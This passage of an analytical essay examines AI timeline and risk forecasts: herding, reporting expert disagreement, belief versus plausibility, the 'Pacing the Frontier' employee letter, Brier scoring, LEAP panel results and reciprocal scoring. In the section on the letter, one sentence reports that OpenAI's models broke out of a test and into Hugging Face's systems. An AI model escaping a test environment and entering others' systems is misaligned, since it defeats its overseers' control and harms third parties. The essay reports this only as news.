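The contrast in the spring is weaker than it looks, because a forecast date moves later as time passes without the milestone being reached. In February 2025, the crowd gave roughly a 30% chance to dates before late June 2026. Someone who held that forecast and learned only that the milestone hadn't arrived by then would have had to spread this 30% over later dates, which by a rough interpolation would have moved the median to 2029 or 2030. The crowd's median moved only to June 2028, so the crowd had probably become more confident of fast progress over those 16 months. The AI Futures authors and the crowd may have been reacting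 in the same way to the same news.

By October the crowd's forecasts had also moved to earlier dates. The median for weakly general AI came forward by more than nine months from June, and the median for a more demanding "general AI" question moved from February 2033 to November 2030. The middle half of the distribution for weakly general AI narrowed from more than five years to about three. The combined distribution mixes each forecaster's own uncertainty with the differences between forecasters, so this narrowing doesn't show that forecasters converged. The distribution also began in September, a month before the date of the forecast, so some forecasters may have thought that an existing system already qualified, or may not have updated their answers.

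In AI Futures' *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a much bigger change to their forecasts. They all forecast that AI good enough to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive during 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

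Lifland and colleagues changed their minds together, which might look like herding, but they had a reason that others can inspect. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which matches 2 to the power of 0.8. Under their most aggressive model in August, the chance of a speed-up this large by November was less than 4%. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had also found strong signs of acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability.

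Much depends on a single estimate. METR said that it would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and with that range the same calculation gives a speed-up due to AI of between 1.2 and 2.4. AI Futures checked its conclusion with several other methods. Most gave dates in 2027, and one gave mid-2028. But one of these methods extrapolates Anthropic's own figures on how much of its research it has automated, so it shares a source with METR's estimate, which is also about Anthropic. If a dozen other forecasters now move to 2027 because of METR's report, their agreement will add very little evidence to it, and none if they move because AI Futures did.

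The Metaculus crowd can't have copied the November post, because the crowd's predicted dates had already moved by 26 October. A good test for herding would be for Metaculus to compare forecasters who updated between METR's report and 10 November with those who updated only after that date, and to ask both groups what changed their minds. If the later group moved further and couldn't name any evidence beyond METR's report, that would be the clearest sign of herding on AI timelines so far.

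## Reporting disagreement and scoring forecasts

Metaculus would need each forecaster's separate answers to look for that kind of herding, but most people who read about an AI forecast see only a median. A median of 5% could come from five experts who say 4%, 5%, 5%, 6% and 7%, or from five who say 0.1%, 0.1%, 5%, 40% and 50%. The first five roughly agree, but only one of the second five gives an estimate close to 5%. A government that plans for 5% in the second case probably doesn't know that the other four experts disagree with that estimate.

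### What to print beside a median

The easiest way to show disagreement is to add the range that holds the middle half of the answers, along with the highest and lowest answers. If the answers form two clusters, the summary should give a median for each.

Readers also need to know whose forecasts a report is quoting. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reported that the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament had put the chance of human extinction from AI this century near 3%. That figure was the AI experts' median. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, which a reader who trusts superforecasters more would have wanted to see.

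The exact question matters at least as much, because experts can give very different probabilities for two events that a journalist could call an AI disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and a 2% chance that by 2050 it would cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity.

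People often leave out a forecast's conditions when they repeat it. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), LEAP's median expert expects AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The median expert gave that assumption an 80% chance, so the two answers together imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The chance would reach 50% in the late 2050s, by a rough interpolation from the experts' other answers.

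A wide range of dates can reflect disagreement between experts or the uncertainty of each expert. Suppose Ann is sure that AGI will arrive in 2030 and Bob is sure that it will arrive in 2060, while Carol and Dan both think the two years are equally likely. Averaging Ann's and Bob's forecasts gives the same distribution as averaging Carol's and Dan's. But Ann and Bob disagree, so it is worth asking them why, whereas Carol and Dan agree and are both unsure. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the white paper on LEAP's first results, individual uncertainty and disagreement between experts each made up about half of the variation. A report should give disagreement and individual uncertainty separately.

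Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, recommend telling decision-makers whether experts disagree about facts, theories or values. They also note that different wordings can shift a forecast of AGI by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. Language models drafted most of this RAND report, and its human authors directed, checked and revised the text.

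The minority's reasons belong in the report too, since a lone dissenter may be the only person who has checked something. A fair summary of the 2023 debate between sceptics and people concerned about AI could be quite short:

Twenty-two people estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or a collapse lasting a million years, by 2100. We chose 11 sceptics and 11 concerned people because they disagreed, so they don't represent any wider group. The sceptics' median was 0.12% (range 0.0001% to 2%). They think the world usually changes slowly and that killing everybody is hard. The concerned group's median was 20% (range 2.4% to 55%). They think AI is advancing quickly and that nobody knows how to make it safe.

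This summary leaves out a combined figure, which would describe neither side.

### Words with fixed meanings

Official assessments often describe disagreement in words. For example, the International AI Safety Report 2026, which more than 100 experts prepared under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says that opinions vary greatly on the risk of people losing control of AI systems. Some experts find such scenarios implausible, while others think them likely enough to deserve attention because the consequences would be so severe. A reader can't tell whether "likely enough" means 1% or 30%, or how many experts hold each view.

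The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, defines its likelihood terms as probability ranges. "Likely" means a chance of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. "Unlikely" means at most 33%, "very unlikely" at most 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%. The panel's authors separately rate their confidence in each finding, from very low to very high, according to how strong the evidence is and how well it agrees.

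The likelihood words would be of little use for reporting forecasts of AI extinction. Both 0.12% and 20% count as "unlikely", so the two sides in the 2023 debate could use the same word even though their forecasts differed by a factor of more than 150. The lowest term also covers everything from zero to 1%, a range that includes most of the sceptics' forecasts.

The confidence ratings would help more. The climate panel generally uses a likelihood word only where it has high confidence in the finding. Under that rule, someone writing about AI extinction would probably have to report low confidence and give no likelihood. This would annoy readers who want a number, but it would tell them both that experts disagree and that the evidence is thin, two things that are easy to confuse.

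Readers can also misread terms that have fixed definitions. David Budescu and his colleagues gave people sentences from the climate panel's reports. Participants took the likelihood terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended, even when they could look up the definitions. Printing the numbers beside the words reduced the problem. AI assessments could borrow the panel's confidence ratings and use plain percentages instead of the likelihood terms.

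### Belief and plausibility

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes a more mathematical way to separate the risk from what people don't know about it. "P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe.

Imagine that you are about to roll a die but have seen only three of its six faces. One has a star and two are blank. Three questions about rolling a star have different answers:

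- How strongly does the evidence support a star? You know of one star among six faces, so your belief is 1/6, or 17%.
- How far does the evidence leave a star possible? Up to four faces could have one, so the plausibility is 4/6, or 67%.
- How likely is a star? A third of the faces you have seen have one, so 1/3 is a reasonable estimate.

Belief is the strength of the evidence for something, and plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it. The gap between them, here 3/6, is ignorance. Once you have seen all six faces, belief, plausibility and probability are equal.

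An expert on AI risk can likewise divide 100% between evidence for a catastrophe, evidence against it, and ignorance. Lohn calculates the probability as the evidence for divided by the total evidence for and against. He shows that two people could then have very different probabilities of catastrophe even if they see exactly the same evidence for one:

| | Evidence for (belief) | Evidence against | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
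|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The die | 16.7% | 33.3% | 50% | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| A possible sceptic | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| A possible concerned expert | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 99.85% | 25% |

If the two sides in the 2023 debate had found the case for catastrophe equally strong, they would have wasted their time arguing about it. Their disagreement would have been about how strong the case against it is and how much is unknown. Lohn doubts that the participants did agree on the case for catastrophe, though nobody asked them. He recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities but also ask separately how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against.

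Those questions seem well worth asking, but the arithmetic is harder to trust because the concerned expert's 25% depends entirely on the ratio of two tiny numbers. If she lowered her evidence against catastrophe from 0.15% to 0.05%, her probability would double to 50%, although she would still be almost completely ignorant.

Combining experts' judgements is even harder. Lohn considers two experts, one 15% confident in a catastrophe and the other 20%. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, their combined belief in a catastrophe is 32% (1 − 0.85 × 0.8). If they represent evidence against a catastrophe, the combined belief is 3% or 4%, depending on the rule for handling conflict between the experts. Lohn admits that such varied results are an important shortcoming.

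These rules also assume that the experts are independent. Suppose ten people each assign 20% to belief and the remaining 80% to ignorance, but they all took their view from the same article. The formula gives a combined belief of 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰), even though the only evidence is that one article. For experts who have read the same material, Lohn recommends a different method that works more like averaging. That method is safer for combining the judgements of AI researchers, who have mostly read the same material.

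### What a signature count measures

Public letters are another way to report what experts think, though readers often pay more attention to the number of signatures than to the text. On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than people can understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing that work.

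Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the workers who signed the petition were not yet asking any company to slow down. A week later, US congressman Josh Gottheimer cited more than 1,300 signatures while calling for mandatory rules on AI (*Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026). The signatories may want such rules, but they hadn't asked for them.

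The count kept rising because the letter stayed open. akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list made on the first day, has 1,134 signatures, and Willison (2026) gives a figure of 1,324 for the published statement in a post of 2 August. To judge either number, one needs to know how many people could have signed. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes an estimate based on LinkedIn's employee numbers:

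| Company | Signatures | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

About 96% of these employees had not signed. Some presumably disagreed, but others may have been unaware of the letter, worried about their jobs or just busy. The totals also include staff such as recruiters and salespeople, and senior researchers seem to have signed at a much higher rate. So the 4% signing rate is a poor estimate of how many employees agree with the letter, and not signing isn't evidence of disagreement.

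The people who signed hold very different views. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world must coordinate to slow down in order to survive. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he thinks planning is better than panicking in a crisis. Their signatures count equally, and people who put the chance of catastrophe at 1% or at 50% could reasonably sign too.

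Careful wording made this possible. The letter asks for the option to slow down and does not describe the worst outcomes. The blogger thezvi admires this and thinks the letter got as many signatures as such a strong statement could. He may be right, but then the number of signatures depends on how cautious the wording is. He also concludes that many employees are "terrified" of what might happen next, but a request for better tools doesn't show that.

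The signatures also aren't independent. People could see who had already signed, and the list began with several companies' chief scientists. Anthropic's chief executive signed, the company endorsed the letter, and its employees supplied 47% of the first day's signatures. Those employees may worry more than people elsewhere, or they may have found it easier to sign something their boss had signed. The letter also came soon after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so everybody was reacting to the same alarming news. Almost a quarter of the first-day signatures were anonymous, which would have somewhat reduced the pressure on those people.

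The letter is good evidence that people who build these systems, including some of the most senior, will publicly ask for a way to slow down. It refutes the claim that only outsiders worry. To find out what most employees think, someone would have to survey a random sample at each company in private and publish the response rate.

### Scoring a forecast with the Brier score

Even a perfect description of disagreement does not show who is right. For questions that resolve, the usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, so lower is better.

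In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts an 8.6% chance, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did. These forecasts score (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95 and (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84, where lower is better. Both are much worse than the 0.25 that anyone would score by always saying 50%.

Over many questions, forecasters can expect their best (lowest) average Brier score if they report the probabilities they believe. Someone who believes an event is 80% likely expects a score of 0.16 if she says 80%, 0.20 if she exaggerates to 100% and 0.25 if she hedges at 50%. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* explains that the Forecasting Research Institute introduced a Brier Index in March 2026 because some people find it confusing that lower scores are better. On the index, perfect foresight gets 100% and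 always saying 50% gets 50%. Forecasters rank the same on either scale.

### What 38 resolved questions showed

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
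| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on the AI questions, but not over all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters partly made up the difference by doing better on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

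In all these cases the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Their better results on AI may therefore reflect a general expectation of rapid change more than knowledge of AI, perhaps because people enter fields they expect to advance.

Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an average participant and one who beats 84% of the others. But the medians did no better than a simple formula that extended the current trend, and individual forecasters also failed to beat a formula that assumed nothing would change. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Extending a trend works well on such questions, but it would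 give no warning of a catastrophe that has never happened.

Accuracy on the 38 questions also had almost no correlation with people's estimates of the risks by 2100. Perhaps skill at short-run forecasting doesn't carry over to long-run risks. But 38 questions measure skill imprecisely, and nearly everyone in the tournament was a good forecaster, which would hide any real link.

### Why everyone's error survives averaging

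Taking medians could not remove errors that nearly everyone shared. On hydrogen, the two groups' medians were $3.00 and $4.00 too low. Any weighted average of the two lies between them, so it would also be at least $3.00 too low.

Extremising makes a shared error worse. Suppose a group's pooled forecast for some advance in AI is 9.7% and the advance then happens. Multiplying the log-odds by 1.5 would have lowered the forecast to 3.4%.

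Adding more forecasters can make an average worse. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a contest on Metaculus between ten professional forecasters and AI forecasting programs. A team of the ten best programs finished 0.26 points per question behind the professionals, a gap well within chance. A team of all 274 programs finished 12.08 points behind, so averaging did not cancel the weaker programs' errors.

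People underestimated AI again after the tournament. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. By his estimate, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies overestimated it slightly. He says his own forecasts were also too slow. This is one person's scoring, and 18 months of rapid progress will make anyone who habitually predicts rapid progress look more accurate. Moving every forecast a few years earlier now would be a mistake, because the next shared error may be in the other direction.

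### LEAP and the forecasts that events overtook

LEAP is useful because it surveys the same people repeatedly. In the spring of 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters used a ten-point scale to rate how much AI will have changed society by 2040, a question LEAP had also asked the previous summer. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The share of experts who thought AI would most likely rank as a "technology of the century", like electricity, rose from 38% to 53%. More experts now give the same answer, which could mean that they learned from the same events or from one another. LEAP could help tell which by publishing the spread within each group every time and asking people what changed their minds.

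In May and June 2026 the panel estimated the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The experts' medians depended heavily on how fast AI improves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) sets their general estimates beside those of four AI models for a similar question:

| Chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
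|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Experts, no assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Four AI models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The first two rows are more useful to a government than the third, because they show what would change the estimate. The models' higher figures are not four more independent opinions, because two of the models come from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. The four models' figures for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The institute notes that a model had matched superforecasters on its benchmark by July 2026, but that benchmark doesn't test forecasts for 2100 either.

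AI has already exceeded some of LEAP's forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of the problems on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. One reader commented that the test had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five. With so few problems, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 62%. The 2026 forecast was still far too low, but the difference was only about three problems. Reporting only the median would also leave out that a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030.

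Another question was about METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task that AI can complete 80% of the time. Length is measured by how long a human expert needs for the task. The time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos. This was already above the public's forecast and close to the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

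A third forecast may have come true early, depending on how one reads the question. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The institute ruled that this didn't count because the models had already been released. But Nolan reported in July that OpenAI had been forced to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials examined its abilities. This looks much closer to what the question describes, though someone must still decide whether a delay and a set of restricted versions amount to restricting the release.

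### Scoring questions that nobody can settle in time

Even in 2100, a single outcome will be weak evidence of who forecast well. If the true chance of catastrophe is 20%, a person who says 0.12% still has an 80% chance of getting a better Brier score than a person who says 20%.

Karger, Monrad, Mellers and Tetlock (2021) proposed a substitute for scoring forecasts against outcomes in *Reciprocal Scoring*. The organiser divides skilled forecasters into two groups that can't communicate with each other. Each person predicts the other group's median forecast and earns more the closer she gets. If she expects the other group to work hard at finding the most defensible answer, her best strategy is to do the same. In a test on questions that did resolve, forecasters paid this way were about as accurate as those paid according to the outcome.

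This scoring method can reward people for conforming. Suppose a forecaster has found evidence that the risk is 20%, but expects the other group to say 3%. If the penalty is the squared distance from the other group's median, she expects a penalty of 0.029 for saying 20% and none for saying 3%. So she says 3%, and the organiser never hears about her evidence. If everyone knows a famous published estimate, both groups may converge on it whether or not it is any good. Bob had the same incentive when employers judged him only by whether he agreed with Ann.

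Reciprocal scoring should therefore work best when anyone who looks carefully will find the relevant evidence, such as a historical frequency, and worst when one person knows something the others don't. Organisers can reduce the harm by asking each forecaster for two numbers, her own estimate and her prediction of other people's, and scoring only the second. The 2022 tournament's organisers did this. A large gap between the two numbers shows that she thinks she is in the minority, and the organisers can ask her why she disagrees.

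The share of a panel expected to choose an answer is easy to confuse with the probability that the answer is correct. In 2025, LEAP asked its panel what percentage of members would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of AI at the end of 2030. *A major flaw* (2025) objected that the Forecasting Research Institute had reported the answers as probabilities, including a 23% chance of rapid progress. Someone who answers 23% may think there is a 23% chance that everybody will call the progress rapid. Or she may be certain that progress will be middling and that 23% of the panel will still call it rapid, which means she sees almost no chance of progress that most people would recognise as rapid. The institute revised its report, according to a reader's comment on its *Introducing LEAP*.

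LEAP's AGI question still depends on colleagues' opinions, because it resolves when more than half of the panel agrees that AGI exists. An expert who expects AGI in 2035, but thinks the panel will take five more years to agree that it exists, should answer 2040. It would be clearer to ask separately when AI will meet the definition and when the panel will agree that it has.
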